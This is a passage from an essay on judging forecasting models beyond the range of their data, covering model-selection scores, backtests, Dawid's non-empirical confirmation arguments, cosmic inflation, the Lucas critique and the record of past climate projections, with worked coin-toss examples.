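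Some philosophers have hoped to use the score much more widely. Hitchcock and Sober suggest treating Ptolemy's and Copernicus's astronomy as two models, each with a claim about what is at the centre and many adjustable details. Norton thinks Sober and his earlier co-author Malcolm Forster moved too quickly from curve-fitting to cases like this. The penalty corrects for random noise, and the choice between the two astronomies did not essentially depend on noise. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to penalise a structural forecasting model by one unit for every assumption in it. Some assumptions may be well established, and others may not be numbers fitted to data.

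### Marginal likelihood

There is another way to allow for flexibility, which does not involve choosing a best value at all. Before looking at the data, the forecaster gives each possible value of the free parameter a prior probability. The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihood over all those values, weighted by the prior:

$$P(D \mid M) = \int P(D \mid \theta, M)\, P(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta$$

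Here $\theta$ stands for the free parameters. The Bayes factor between two models is the ratio of their marginal likelihoods.

Suppose the forecaster treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally probable, which is called a uniform prior. For the ten tosses, the marginal likelihood is

$$\int_0^1 p^7(1-p)^3\,dp = \frac{7!\,3!}{11!} = \frac{1}{1320}$$

If the coin is fair, the probability of the data is 1/1024, so the evidence favours the fair coin by a factor of 1.29. Values of $p$ near 0.7 fit better than 0.5 does, but the forecaster also gave some prior probability to values such as 0.1 and 0.95, which fit very badly and lower the average.

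We can also reach 1/1320 through a series of forecasts. By the rules of probability, the probability of the whole sequence is the probability of the first toss, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

$$P(D \mid M) = P(x_1 \mid M) \times P(x_2 \mid x_1, M) \times \dots \times P(x_{10} \mid x_1, \dots, x_9, M)$$

With a uniform prior, the probability that the next toss is heads, after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. It starts at one half, rises after each head and falls after each tail. The last column of the table shows the biased-coin model's running product divided by the fair coin's.

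| Toss | Result | Probability under the biased-coin model | Probability under the fair coin | Biased-coin model relative to fair coin so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Heads | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | Tails | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Heads | 3/5 | 1/2 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Heads | 4/6 | 1/2 | 1.07 |
| 6 | Heads | 5/7 | 1/2 | 1.52 |
| 7 | Tails | 2/8 | 1/2 | 0.76 |
| 8 | Heads | 6/9 | 1/2 | 1.02 |
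| 9 | Tails | 3/10 | 1/2 | 0.61 |
| 10 | Heads | 7/11 | 1/2 | 0.78 |

Multiplying the ten fractions for the biased-coin model gives 30,240/39,916,800, or 1/1320. The final 0.78 is 1024/1320, which favours the fair coin by the same factor of 1.29.

Old data can therefore test a model in much the same way as new data, provided that someone fixed the model and its prior without using those data. Even if the tosses took place a century ago, each probability in the table depends only on the prior and the earlier tosses, so the forecaster cannot adjust the model to fit the toss being predicted. These probabilities also quantify Worrall's point that a result supports a theory less when it was needed to set a free parameter.

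The two scores can disagree. If 100 tosses gave 60 heads, the biased-coin model's Akaike score would be about one unit higher than the fair coin's, but its marginal likelihood with a uniform prior would be slightly lower. The Akaike score estimates how well the fitted value would predict another 100 tosses, while the marginal likelihood measures how well the model and its prior would have forecast the 100 we already have. The marginal likelihood seems better suited to judging a model's core assumption, but it requires a prior that people can defend.

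### Ways to get a misleading score

Suppose someone sees the seven heads and then proposes a model in which the chance of heads is exactly 0.7. This model has no free parameters, so its Akaike score is −6.11, which is better than the fair coin's. Norton gives a general version of this trick and points out that the formula cannot detect it. The marginal likelihood has the same weakness. If someone looks at the tosses and then spreads the prior evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, the biased-coin model's marginal likelihood is 2.1 times the fair coin's.

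People can also disagree honestly about the prior. Someone who had examined the coin beforehand, and was sure that any bias would be towards heads, might have spread the prior evenly between 0.5 and 1. The tosses would then favour the biased coin by a factor of 1.38, instead of favouring the fair coin by a factor of 1.29. Both factors are close to 1, and ten tosses are too few to settle the matter. With 70 heads in 100 tosses, even the uniform prior would favour the biased coin by a factor of more than 400.

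That larger factor depends on having 100 separate tosses. If an analyst copied each of the ten results into a spreadsheet ten times, the calculation would give the same factor of more than 400, even though the ten actual tosses slightly favour the fair coin. Real data rarely contain exact copies, but they often contain readings that partly repeat one another. Electricity demand at three o'clock is a good guide to demand at four, so a day of hourly readings contains far fewer than 24 independent pieces of evidence about how people respond to heat.

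Trying many models causes a different problem. Suppose a forecaster tests 20 worthless models, each with a 1-in-20 chance of fitting well enough to look impressive. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them looks impressive is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If each model has a 1-in-20 chance of fitting the data well by luck, a forecaster who tries 20 models and reports only the best will have a good fit to report 64 per cent of the time. Requiring each model to achieve a fit that luck would produce only once in 400 tries would reduce this to about 5 per cent. Readers can apply this correction only if they know how many models the forecaster tried. The right correction may be smaller for 20 variants of the same curve, because similar models tend to succeed and fail together.

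### Tests on held-back data

A common way to guard against overfitting is to fit a model to some of the data and test it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with different parts held back. For the coin, we can leave out one toss at a time and estimate the bias from the other nine. If the missing toss is a head, six of the other nine are heads, so the estimate gives it a probability of 6/9; a missing tail gets 2/9. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives about 0.00064. A fair coin gives the same tosses a probability of about 0.00098, which is 1.52 times as high.

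In a backtest, the forecaster fits the model to the data before some date and compares its forecasts with what came next. This is closer to real forecasting than leaving out tosses from the middle of a sequence, but the result can depend heavily on where the data are split. If we estimate the coin's bias from the first five tosses and test it on the last five, the fair-coin model predicts better than the fitted one. It also predicts better if we split the data after the eighth toss, but the fitted model predicts better if we split them after the seventh or the ninth.

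Trying every division of the data and reporting the most flattering one has the same problem as trying many models and reporting the best. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Inoue and Rossi warn that this problem can arise when researchers choose how much data to use for estimation. They propose evaluating forecasts over a wide range of amounts instead of just one.

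A further problem with backtests is that the forecaster usually knows what happened. An electricity forecaster who fits her model only to data through 2015 still knows whether demand later rose or levelled off. This may influence which causes she includes and which kind of curve she tries, even if she doesn't mean it to. A backtest is more convincing if she published the model before the test period, or if someone who did not know the outcome made these choices.

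*In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (Inoue and Kilian, 2005) questions economists' frequent practice of treating success on held-back data as the proper test and dismissing a good fit to the full sample as probably spurious. The paper tries to explain why one variable often seems to predict another when researchers test the full sample but not when they hold data back, as with dividend levels and stock returns. The usual explanation is that the full-sample test found a pattern that was not there.

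Inoue and Kilian's 2002 working paper of the same title explains why holding data back does not prevent people from searching for a good result. Once a researcher has seen how the model did on the held-back data, she can try another variable before publishing. Even if nobody cheats, the published results will be misleading in the same way if several researchers each test a different variable and only the successful ones publish. A standard full-sample test allows for the number of variables in the model, but neither it nor an ordinary held-back test allows for the variables that someone tried and left out.

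Holding data back also weakens the test, because the test can use only part of the data. Suppose a coin comes up heads 60 per cent of the time. If we toss it 100 times and call it biased when we get at least 59 heads, we will detect the bias about 62 per cent of the time, and we would wrongly call a fair coin biased less than 5 per cent of the time. If we instead use 50 tosses to form a hypothesis and test it on the other 50, we need at least 32 heads to keep false positives below 5 per cent, and we will detect the bias only about 34 per cent of the time. A hypothesis may therefore fail on held-back data simply because there was too little of it.

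Inoue and Kilian used simulations to compare full-sample tests with tests based on a series of one-step-ahead forecasts. When nobody had searched among models, the full-sample tests were better at detecting a real relationship in every setting simulated. Inoue and Kilian then assumed that a researcher had chosen between two candidate variables, and corrected the tests for this choice. Full-sample tests for an effect in one particular direction were still better, but those for an effect in either direction sometimes did worse than the forecast-based tests.

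Forecasters still need to backtest despite these results. Inoue and Kilian asked whether a relationship exists, and they note that choosing the best forecasting model is a different question. They see it as an advantage of full-sample tests that they can detect a relationship that held for the first half of the data and then disappeared, which tests on held-back data may miss. But a forecaster mostly needs to know whether the relationship still holds. Their proofs also assume that the data's statistical properties stay the same over time, which is not true of something that doubles every few days, and they compare a simple linear model with a larger one that contains it. Forecasters choosing between two different growth curves therefore can't rely on those proofs.

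### Beyond the range of the data

Suppose a coin has been tossed ten times, and someone proposes that it is fair for those ten tosses and lands heads every time after that. This model gives the ten results a probability of 1/1024, as the ordinary fair-coin model does, and neither has a free parameter. The two models therefore have equal Akaike scores and marginal likelihoods, and they perform equally in cross-validation and in every possible backtest. But they give heads on the eleventh toss different probabilities, 1 and 1/2. We reject the strange model because of what we knew about coins before these ten tosses.

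The outbreak in the first section is a more realistic case, since on day 15 nobody could tell from the counts whether there was a ceiling or how high it was. The Akaike score subtracts one unit for the ceiling because it is an extra free parameter, so doubling without limit scores higher, even though it cannot be right in the long run because the population is finite. The marginal likelihoods would be almost equal if the prior covered only ceilings of 100,000 or more.

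Norton discusses a related complaint by Wayne Myrvold and William Harper, who found cases in which the Akaike score fails to pick hypotheses that extrapolate successfully. Norton replies that we can expect good extrapolation only if the models we are comparing include the truth. This defends the mathematics but doesn't help a forecaster, who usually can't tell from the data whether the condition holds. The same difficulty affects rival curves fitted to AI time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that AI systems can complete. To choose between curves that agree over the range of the data, a forecaster needs later observations or knowledge from outside the data, such as, in an epidemic, the number of people in the region who could still catch the disease.

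## Reasons to believe a theory before it has been tested

If nobody can catch the disease twice, the total number of cases in the hypothetical outbreak cannot exceed the region's population, whichever curve fits the early counts. Researchers in other fields have also trusted theories for reasons that don't come from the data those theories fit, and some of these reasons are much better than others.

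### Derivation from a tested theory

If a well-tested theory implies a model's core assumption, the evidence for the theory also supports the assumption. Physicists believed in gravitational waves on these grounds for decades before they detected any. General relativity implies that some moving masses send out ripples in space and time, and the theory had already passed tests in the solar system. In 1972, two leading physicists wrote that the theory predicted the waves "unequivocally" (Wolf, 2023, *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*). The early searches found nothing, but astronomers later found indirect evidence in a pair of stars whose orbit was shrinking, and in 2016 physicists announced the first direct detection.

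Cosmologists took a bigger risk with the same theory when they applied it to the whole universe, because they had tested it only over distances up to the size of the solar system, more than 15 powers of ten smaller. In 1930 Arthur Eddington pointed out that Einstein's first model of the universe, a static one from 1917, was unstable, so the slightest disturbance would start it expanding or contracting. Einstein later wrote that the instability alone was enough to make him give up the model, apart from Edwin Hubble's observations of receding galaxies, which astronomers could still interpret in more than one way.

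This kind of support can fail because the derivation is wrong. Physicists argued for decades about whether general relativity implied gravitational waves, and Einstein at one point concluded that it did not. It can also fail because the theory breaks down in new conditions, as Newton's theory of gravity did for Mercury's orbit.

Forecasters therefore need evidence that the theory holds in the conditions they are forecasting, and they need to write out the derivation so that others can see which premises they have added. The size of the population implies that the outbreak has a ceiling, but in a region of five million people, the health agency can't work out from population size alone whether that ceiling is 100,000 or a million. It also needs claims about how people meet and infect one another, and it has to support those claims separately. Arguments that start from expected utility theory,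 a mathematical account of rational choice, and end with forecasts about advanced AI also need additional premises that have to be supported separately.

### Testing the parts

The electricity company can't observe demand on a 45-degree day, but it can test parts of a structural model of that demand. It can run air conditioners in a heated room to see how much power they use, and survey households to find out how many have one. If the core assumption is that people will keep their air conditioners running whatever the cost, neither test checks it, and the forecast still depends on a guess.

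Testing the other parts of a theory supports an untested part if they could not succeed without it. Wolf's example is the Higgs mechanism, the part of the standard model of particle physics that gives particles their mass. Without it, the model's equations treated several particles as massless, though physicists knew they had mass. The model's many successes therefore already depended on the mechanism, or on something that did the same job. Physicists were confident enough to spend decades and billions of dollars on a machine that could look for the Higgs particle, and they found it in 2012.

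The parts of a forecasting model are rarely so closely connected that evidence for one supports the others. For example, a model's figures for air conditioners would be just as accurate if everyone switched them off at 45 degrees. Small doubts about the parts also add up. If a model needs five independent assumptions and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59 per cent.

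*The life cycle of scientific principles* (2025) addresses Duhem's problem, that a test bears on a whole group of assumptions at once. It says we can divide the credit among them in very simple cases. For harder cases, it recommends assessing a principle by testing different theories that contain it. The electricity company could similarly collect models from hotter countries that make the same assumption about how people respond to heat, and check them against demand there.

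### Agreement among models

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed that biologists study the same problem with several models, all known to be oversimplified, that simplify it in different ways. If the models all lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one simplification.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 to treating agreement among models as evidence, because the models may agree only because they share a false assumption. If we knew that one of the models was true, anything they all implied would also have to be true. But usually we know that all of them are false in some respect, so it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence about the world.

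Suppose a health agency has three models of an outbreak. One divides people by age, another by town, and the third follows simulated individuals. All three forecast that cases will peak in June, and all three assume that people will go on meeting as often as they do now. If people start staying at home, all three forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose each of three models has an 80 per cent chance of forecasting a June peak if there is going to be one, and a 30 per cent chance if there isn't. One such forecast has a Bayes factor of 2.7 in favour of a June peak. Three with independent errors have a combined factor of 19, but if the models share an assumption that determines which month they all forecast, the combined factor is still 2.7.

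When forecasting models all share a core assumption, their agreement does not support that assumption. To use agreement as evidence, a forecaster needs to list what the models have in common and then find other models that differ on those points.

### Dawid's three arguments

String theory is an extreme case of an untested theory. It treats particles as tiny vibrating strings and aims to describe gravity together with the other forces. Its distinctive effects would appear only at energies far beyond those of present experiments, yet many of its experts have trusted it for decades. In a 2013 book, the philosopher Richard Dawid set out three arguments that he thought explained this trust.

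Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, contrasts these arguments with appeals to a theory's beauty or to a famous physicist's gut feeling. Nobody has a clear measure of beauty, and people who argue from it offer no observations showing that beautiful theories tend to be right. Dawid relies on observations about how research has gone. The theory does not predict these observations, but they may indicate how many other theories could account for the same data. If few could, the theory that scientists found is more likely to be viable, which for Dawid means agreeing with all the data that anyone could collect within a given range of conditions.

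The no-alternatives argument applies when a long and serious search for rivals to a theory has found none. The search would have to fail if no rivals existed, so its failure is some evidence that there are few.

The argument from unexpected explanations applies when a theory turns out to explain things it was not built to explain. String theorists found, for example, that their theory could account for the entropy of certain black holes. Suppose physicists have ten solvable problems and only two theories are possible. On average, each theory must solve at least five of the problems. If a thousand theories are possible, we have no reason to expect one built for a single problem to solve any of the others. Unexpected success therefore suggests that few theories are possible, though Dawid admits that the problems may instead be connected in some way unrelated to the theory. *No alternative to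 proliferation* (2017), a critical assessment of his criteria, also notes that he gives several explanations for such success that do not require the theory to be viable.

In his meta-inductive argument, Dawid treats the record of similar theories as evidence for an untested one. String theory extends the methods that physicists used to build the standard model, and those methods led to a series of successful predictions. But string theory is much harder to understand than its predecessors, so it may not share their prospects. Wolf also describes an objection from Chall, who argues that any replacement for the standard model must reproduce its successes anyway, so we should not count them again as a good record. Dawid replied that the success of a whole line of research is a separate fact, which neither theory predicts.

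### The mathematics of a failed search

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, give the first of these arguments a formal proof. Let $T$ be the claim that the theory agrees with all past and future observations, $F$ the failure to find a rival, and $Y$ the unknown number of rivals. A rival must meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiments. The proof makes five assumptions:

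- If we already knew the number of rivals, the failed search would tell us nothing more about whether the theory is right.
- The number of rivals is independent of how hard the problem is for the scientists working on it.
- Having more rivals never makes a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
- Having more rivals never makes the theory more likely to be right.
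- For at least one pair of numbers that we consider possible, the smaller number makes the theory more likely to be right and, at some level of difficulty, makes a failed search more likely.

It follows that $P(T \mid F) > P(T)$. This holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many rivals, as long as they are not certain.

The proof does not tell us how large the increase is. Suppose "few rivals" and "many rivals" are equally likely, and the theory has a probability of 0.5 of being right if rivals are few and 0.1 if they are many. Before the search, its probability is 0.30. Suppose also that the search fails with probability 0.8 if rivals are few and 0.4 if they are many. After a failed search, the probability that rivals are few is

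$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.67$$

and the probability that the theory is right is

$$0.67 \times 0.5 + 0.33 \times 0.1 = 0.37$$

The search is twice as likely to fail when there are few rivals as when there are many, but its failure multiplies the odds of the theory by only 1.35, because even a theory with few rivals may be wrong. The next table shows the effect of changing only the chance that the search fails when there are many rivals.

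| Chance of a failed search if rivals are many | Probability that rivals are few, after the failure | Probability that the theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Even a search that was certain to find rivals if there were many raises the probability only to 0.50. To raise it further, we would need some other reason to believe the theory.

Dawid and colleagues recognise that a failed search may instead show that the problem is too hard. The first row of the table could describe such a case. Suppose there is an even chance that the problem is too hard for today's scientists and their search is bound to fail. If it is not too hard, the search fails with probability 0.6 when rivals are few and 0.4 when they are many. The overall probabilities of failure are then 0.8 and 0.7. A failed search raises the probability that the problem is too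 hard from 50 to 67 per cent, but raises the probability of the theory only from 30 to 31 per cent.

### How strong the support can be

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof cannot guarantee more than a negligible increase in a theory's probability. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the priors needed for a significant increase are plausible in a successful field of research. Both could be right, since the increase could be significant in particular fields even if the proof does not guarantee it. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, makes the more basic complaint that the proof can't persuade anyone who does not already accept this kind of evidence.

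Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives is a reason to expect a search for rival theories to fail even when many exist. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. The astronomers who looked for the planet Vulcan had no serious alternative to Newton's theory of gravity, though one existed and Einstein later found it. Magnus (2009, *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*) thinks Stanford's argument improves on the older argument that past theories mostly proved false, because it also explains why science falls short when it does.

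Dawid can reply that anyone who trusts a tested theory's next prediction faces the same problem. The data so far would also support any unknown rival that fits them, yet we trust the theories engineers use to build bridges. To trust any theory, we have to believe that such rivals are scarce. This seems right, but it doesn't show that they are equally scarce everywhere. Engineers have built many bridges, and each one that stands is further evidence about the theory they used.

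In probability theory, evidence confirms a claim if it raises the claim's probability at all. The physicist Carlo Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, points out that meeting one Chinese person in Piccadilly Circus would, in this sense, confirm that most Londoners are Chinese. Scientists normally use "confirmation" to mean evidence strong enough to rely on, and he complains that some string theorists were happy to blur the two meanings.

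Rovelli adds that a theory lacks alternatives only under certain assumptions. He works on loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory. Its supporters also call their theory "the only game in town", because they start from different assumptions. Rovelli also lists things that string theorists expected but nobody has found, such as new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. String theory is flexible enough to survive these failures, but if finding the particles would have raised its probability, not finding them must lower it. Yet Joe Polchinski, a prominent string theorist, put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5 per cent.

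Dawid accepts much of this. He writes that arguments like his have never conclusively established a theory in any field, and that none of his three can be shown to give significant support alone. He thinks they are stronger together because they all bear on the number of possible rivals. If scientists were not clever enough to find the rivals, we would not expect their theories to keep passing tests, so a good record helps to rule out that explanation for a failed search. In the worked example, suppose such a record had already raised the probability of "few rivals" to 0.8. The record would raise the theory's probability from 0.30 to 0.42, and a failed search would raise it further to 0.46, which still leaves the theory more likely wrong than right.

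Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, argues that his view gives scientists a reason to pursue other approaches rather than neglect them, because a failed search for alternatives means little if hardly anyone was searching.

### The dispute over cosmic inflation

Cosmic inflation is the theory that the universe expanded extremely fast for a tiny fraction of a second near its beginning. Most cosmologists accept it, and it has much more supporting data than string theory, but they still disagree about whether those data have tested it.

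Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb criticized the theory of cosmic inflation in 2013, after the Planck satellite had measured the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Physics Today's *cosmic inflation debate bleeds into popular science media* describes how three defenders replied in 2014 that the theory was on a stronger footing than ever. In 2017 the critics published an article for a general audience. Scientific American's *Is a Popular Theory of Cosmic Creation Pseudoscience?* quotes their claim that inflation is "so flexible that no experiment can ever disprove it". Thirty-three scientists, including Stephen Hawking, signed a reply saying that inflation had faced many tests and "so far has passed every one" (Stanford News, 2017).

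These claims conflict less than they seem to. One survey that Wolf cites counted 74 versions of just the simplest kind of inflation, and they make different predictions, so an experiment can refute one version without refuting the others. Planck's failure to find gravitational waves from the early universe counted against many of the simplest versions, and the ones it favoured need more parameters. *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology* (2025) discusses theories whose predictions differ but can be so close that we may never be able to measure the difference.

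Wolf therefore applies Dawid's three arguments to inflation. It does very well on unexpected explanations. Alan Guth was studying a question in particle physics when he realised that rapid expansion would explain why the universe is so nearly uniform and space so nearly flat. Physicists then found that this expansion would also turn tiny quantum fluctuations into the slight unevenness from which galaxies grew, and they predicted the statistical pattern of that unevenness long before anyone observed it.

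It is too early to say that inflation has no alternatives. Some physicists, including Ijjas and Steinhardt, think an earlier universe contracted and then "bounced" into ours. Their models can also explain the universe's uniformity and flatness, and some predict no significant gravitational waves from that period, but they need complicated additions to avoid becoming unstable at the bounce. Wolf leaves this for physicists to settle.

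Wolf disagrees with Dawid and McCoy about the record of similar theories. They argue that particle physics and general relativity have both succeeded in new conditions before, so physicists can have some trust in a theory that combines them, as inflation does. Wolf thinks the earlier successes were of a different kind. General relativity implied gravitational waves, and the standard model contradicted observation without the Higgs mechanism. The big bang theory does not imply inflation, and it agrees with observation without it as long as the universe started in a very special state. Many physicists find such a start too unlikely to accept, but Sabine Hossenfelder argues that we can't call it unlikely without knowing the probabilities of the different ways a universe might start. Wolf concludes that Dawid's arguments do not yet make a compelling case for inflation.

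### Using these arguments for forecasts

Anyone who argues that a forecasting model has no rivals first needs to show that capable people have tried hard to build a rival and would probably have succeeded if it were possible. Trend models seldom meet this condition, because anyone can quickly draw another curve through the same points. A failed search for rivals also supports general claims better than exact ones. Physicists were very confident in the Higgs mechanism before 2012 but not in any particular version of it, and Dawid and colleagues do not count theories as rivals if they differ only in the value of a parameter. A failed search might support the claim that outbreaks level off, but not an estimate of how many hospital beds a health agency should prepare.

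If a model explains something it was not built to explain, that is a reason to believe it only if there is a record of what the modeller set out to explain and some reason to think that most other models would not give the same result. Suppose a model built to match case counts also matches hospital admissions. This is weak support, because admissions rise and fall with cases in almost any model. The support would be stronger if the model also gave the right proportion of children among the cases without being adjusted to do so.

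A forecaster who appeals to a track record has to decide which earlier models are similar before looking at how they did, and has to include the failures. Suppose three of an agency's four earlier outbreak models forecast the ceiling well. The rule for estimating the next coin toss gives the new model a 4/6, or 67 per cent, probability of doing the same. If we count every agency's models instead, and only five out of 20 did well, the probability falls to 6/22, or 27 per cent. Dawid suggests counting only earlier theories that had also survived a serious search for rivals. Most kinds of forecast would have very few such cases, so it may be more practical to look at models from fields such as climate science, economics and energy that later faced conditions their authors had never observed.

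## How untested models fared in climate science, economics and energy

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether a model needs realistic assumptions for its forecasts to be trustworthy. Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* argued that it does not. He wanted economists to judge a theory by how well it predicts what they use it to explain. In one of his examples, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations for the paths of the balls. A model that assumes he solves them will predict his shots well, even though he can't.

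In 1976 Robert Lucas described a danger in relying on past predictive success. Governments then used large statistical models, and economists had estimated the relations in them from past data. Lucas argued that these relations partly reflect what people expect the government to do, so they may change when policy changes. In symbols,

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is what the government does and $\varepsilon$ is chance. The government's policy rule is $\lambda$, and $\theta$ stands for the free parameters. If $\theta$ depends on $\lambda$, an estimate of $\theta$ from years under one policy rule may be wrong under another.

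Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, depends on how far inflation $\pi$ differs from the inflation that people expect, $\pi^e$:

$$u = 5 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Suppose that for many years inflation varies between 0 and 4 per cent, and people expect 2 per cent. Unemployment is 6 per cent in years without inflation and 4 per cent in years when inflation is 4 per cent. An economist who knows nothing about expectations can fit these years perfectly with the line $u = 6 - \pi/2$, and may advise the government to accept 6 per cent inflation to get unemployment down to 3 per cent. This works only until people come to expect 6 per cent inflation, at which point unemployment goes back to 5 per cent.

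The economist's line and the model with expectations fit the old data equally well, so the Bayes factor between them is 1. More years of data under the old policy would not change this, but data from places with different policies might. In 1973, Lucas compared 18 countries and found that extra spending raised output much less where spending was most erratic, as in Argentina.

Friedman's test still applies, because a wrong forecast under the new policy counts against the model. But the government has to choose the policy before it sees the result. Friedman warned in 1967 that accepting more inflation would not keep unemployment down for long, and in the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment. He predicted this correctly by reasoning about why inflation and unemployment had been related in the past.

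### Climate projections

Climate modellers also had to forecast conditions that nobody had observed. Their models calculate how temperature responds to a forcing, which is a change in the balance between the energy the earth receives and the energy it gives off. Carbon dioxide (CO2) is the most important source of forcing, but other gases, airborne particles, volcanoes and the sun contribute too. A projection can be wrong because the model miscalculates the warming or cooling that a forcing causes, or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. It would be useful to tell these two errors apart, since modellers can't be expected to foresee economic growth or new technology.

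For their main analysis in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 climate projections, published between 1970 and 2001, with what happened afterwards. They searched the literature for old papers that projected both future temperatures and future CO2, and added the main projections from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Each comparison ran from the projection's publication to 2017, or to the year in which the projection ended.

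They first compared the projections, as issued, with observed warming. Ten of the 17 were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

They then compared how much warming went with a given amount of forcing, using

$$TCR_{\text{implied}} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

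$\Delta T$ is the change in temperature, and $\Delta F$ is the change in forcing due to human activity. $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from a doubling of CO2, which they took to be 3.7 watts per square metre. The result is roughly the warming we would see by the time CO2 had doubled.

Suppose a model projects 0.3 degrees of warming per decade from an extra 0.6 watts per square metre of forcing, but the earth warms by only 0.2 degrees. The formula gives 1.85 degrees for the model. If the actual forcing rose by only 0.4 watts, the formula also gives 1.85 degrees for the earth, so the model's response was right and the error came from the emissions the modellers assumed. If the forcing rose by 0.6 watts as projected, the figure for the earth is 1.23 degrees, so the model was too sensitive.

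On this second measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 means perfect agreement and a score below 0 means a forecast of no change would have done better. Some scores differed greatly between the two measures.

| Projection | Skill as issued | Skill after allowing for actual forcing |
|---|---|---|
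| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1988, high emissions | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, low emissions | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The average stayed the same, which suggests that the correction does more than excuse failures. Mitchell's projection looked excellent as issued but was one of the three that failed after the correction. He and several others in the 1970s left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made their models respond too strongly. They also left out every forcing except CO2, which made the total forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the projected temperatures came out right.

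James Hansen's 1988 study, which he presented to the US Congress, included three warming scenarios. He called the middle one perhaps the most plausible, but it overestimated the warming by about 54 per cent. Its forcing rose 27 per cent faster than the actual forcing, which explains a large part of the error but probably not all of it. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model still seems to have warmed about a fifth too much for a given forcing, though this is within the uncertainty.

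All three of Hansen's scenarios came from the same model, so the method should give them similar scores after adjusting for forcing. The low-emissions scenario scored much worse because its forcing stopped rising after 2000 while its oceans were still warming in response to earlier forcing, and the formula does not account for that delay. "Consistent" is also a lenient standard when the record is short and noisy. For the 2001 IPCC projection, the uncertainty range for the corrected skill score runs from −0.13 to 0.98.

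Even so, the early modellers correctly forecast warming, based on what physicists knew about CO2. A trend model fitted to recent temperatures would have forecast more cooling, because scientists in the 1970s thought that the world had been cooling for several decades. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that the record should increase our confidence that today's models are right "for mostly the right reasons". The word "mostly" is important, given how Mitchell got his temperatures right.

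We can use the same method on other forecasts if their assumed inputs were published and the actual inputs can be measured independently of the outcome. For example, we can re-score Biological Anchors, a forecast of when AI will reach human-level abilities, using the computing power that developers actually bought. Re-scoring does little to help a coastal town that built its sea wall for the wrong temperature, because the town needed the emissions forecast to be right as well.

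### Whether tuning data can support a model

Modellers test climate models against past temperatures, but they often use the same temperatures to set the models' free parameters, which they call tuning or calibration. Aerosols, small airborne particles from industry and other sources, are the standard example. They cool the planet overall, but nobody knows exactly by how much, so modellers may choose the value that best matches the past. A model that responds too strongly to CO2 can then still match past temperatures if its aerosol cooling is also too strong. It would predict too much warming if CO2 kept rising and the air became cleaner.

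Many climate scientists think that data used to tune a model cannot also be evidence for it. Steele and Werndl (2013) argue in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* that probability theory contains no such rule. The data used to find the best version of a model can also be evidence for one model over another, as with the marginal likelihood in the coin example.

Harvey and Kaufmann (2002) compared two groups of climate models with two and a half centuries of temperature records. One group included only human influences, and the other included natural influences as well. They tried a wide range of values for aerosol cooling and for the climate's sensitivity to CO2. The versions that fitted best all included natural influences and had aerosol effects in the weaker half of the range. The records therefore supported the second group of models and narrowed the range for aerosol cooling.

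Worrall holds that data can support a model only if they were not needed to set its parameters. Steele and Werndl reply that splitting the data this way can throw away information, and that all the data can be used both to set the parameters and to support the model.

They do accept that we can't count the same evidence twice. A detective who already suspects a rich guest because of an earring at the scene has no reason to become more suspicious when she considers the earring again. Similarly, climate scientists may have dropped many models for not fitting past temperatures. If so, the surviving models' good fit is already part of the reason for taking them seriously.

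In *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, Frisch (2014) defends weak predictivism for climate models, arguing that their good features can be hard to detect except through successful predictions. This seems plausible for a large climate model, because even an expert may be unable to tell from the code whether a good fit came from the physics or from many small adjustments. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science*, Frisch also warns that people can misuse probability theory and exaggerate how much a fact supports a model.

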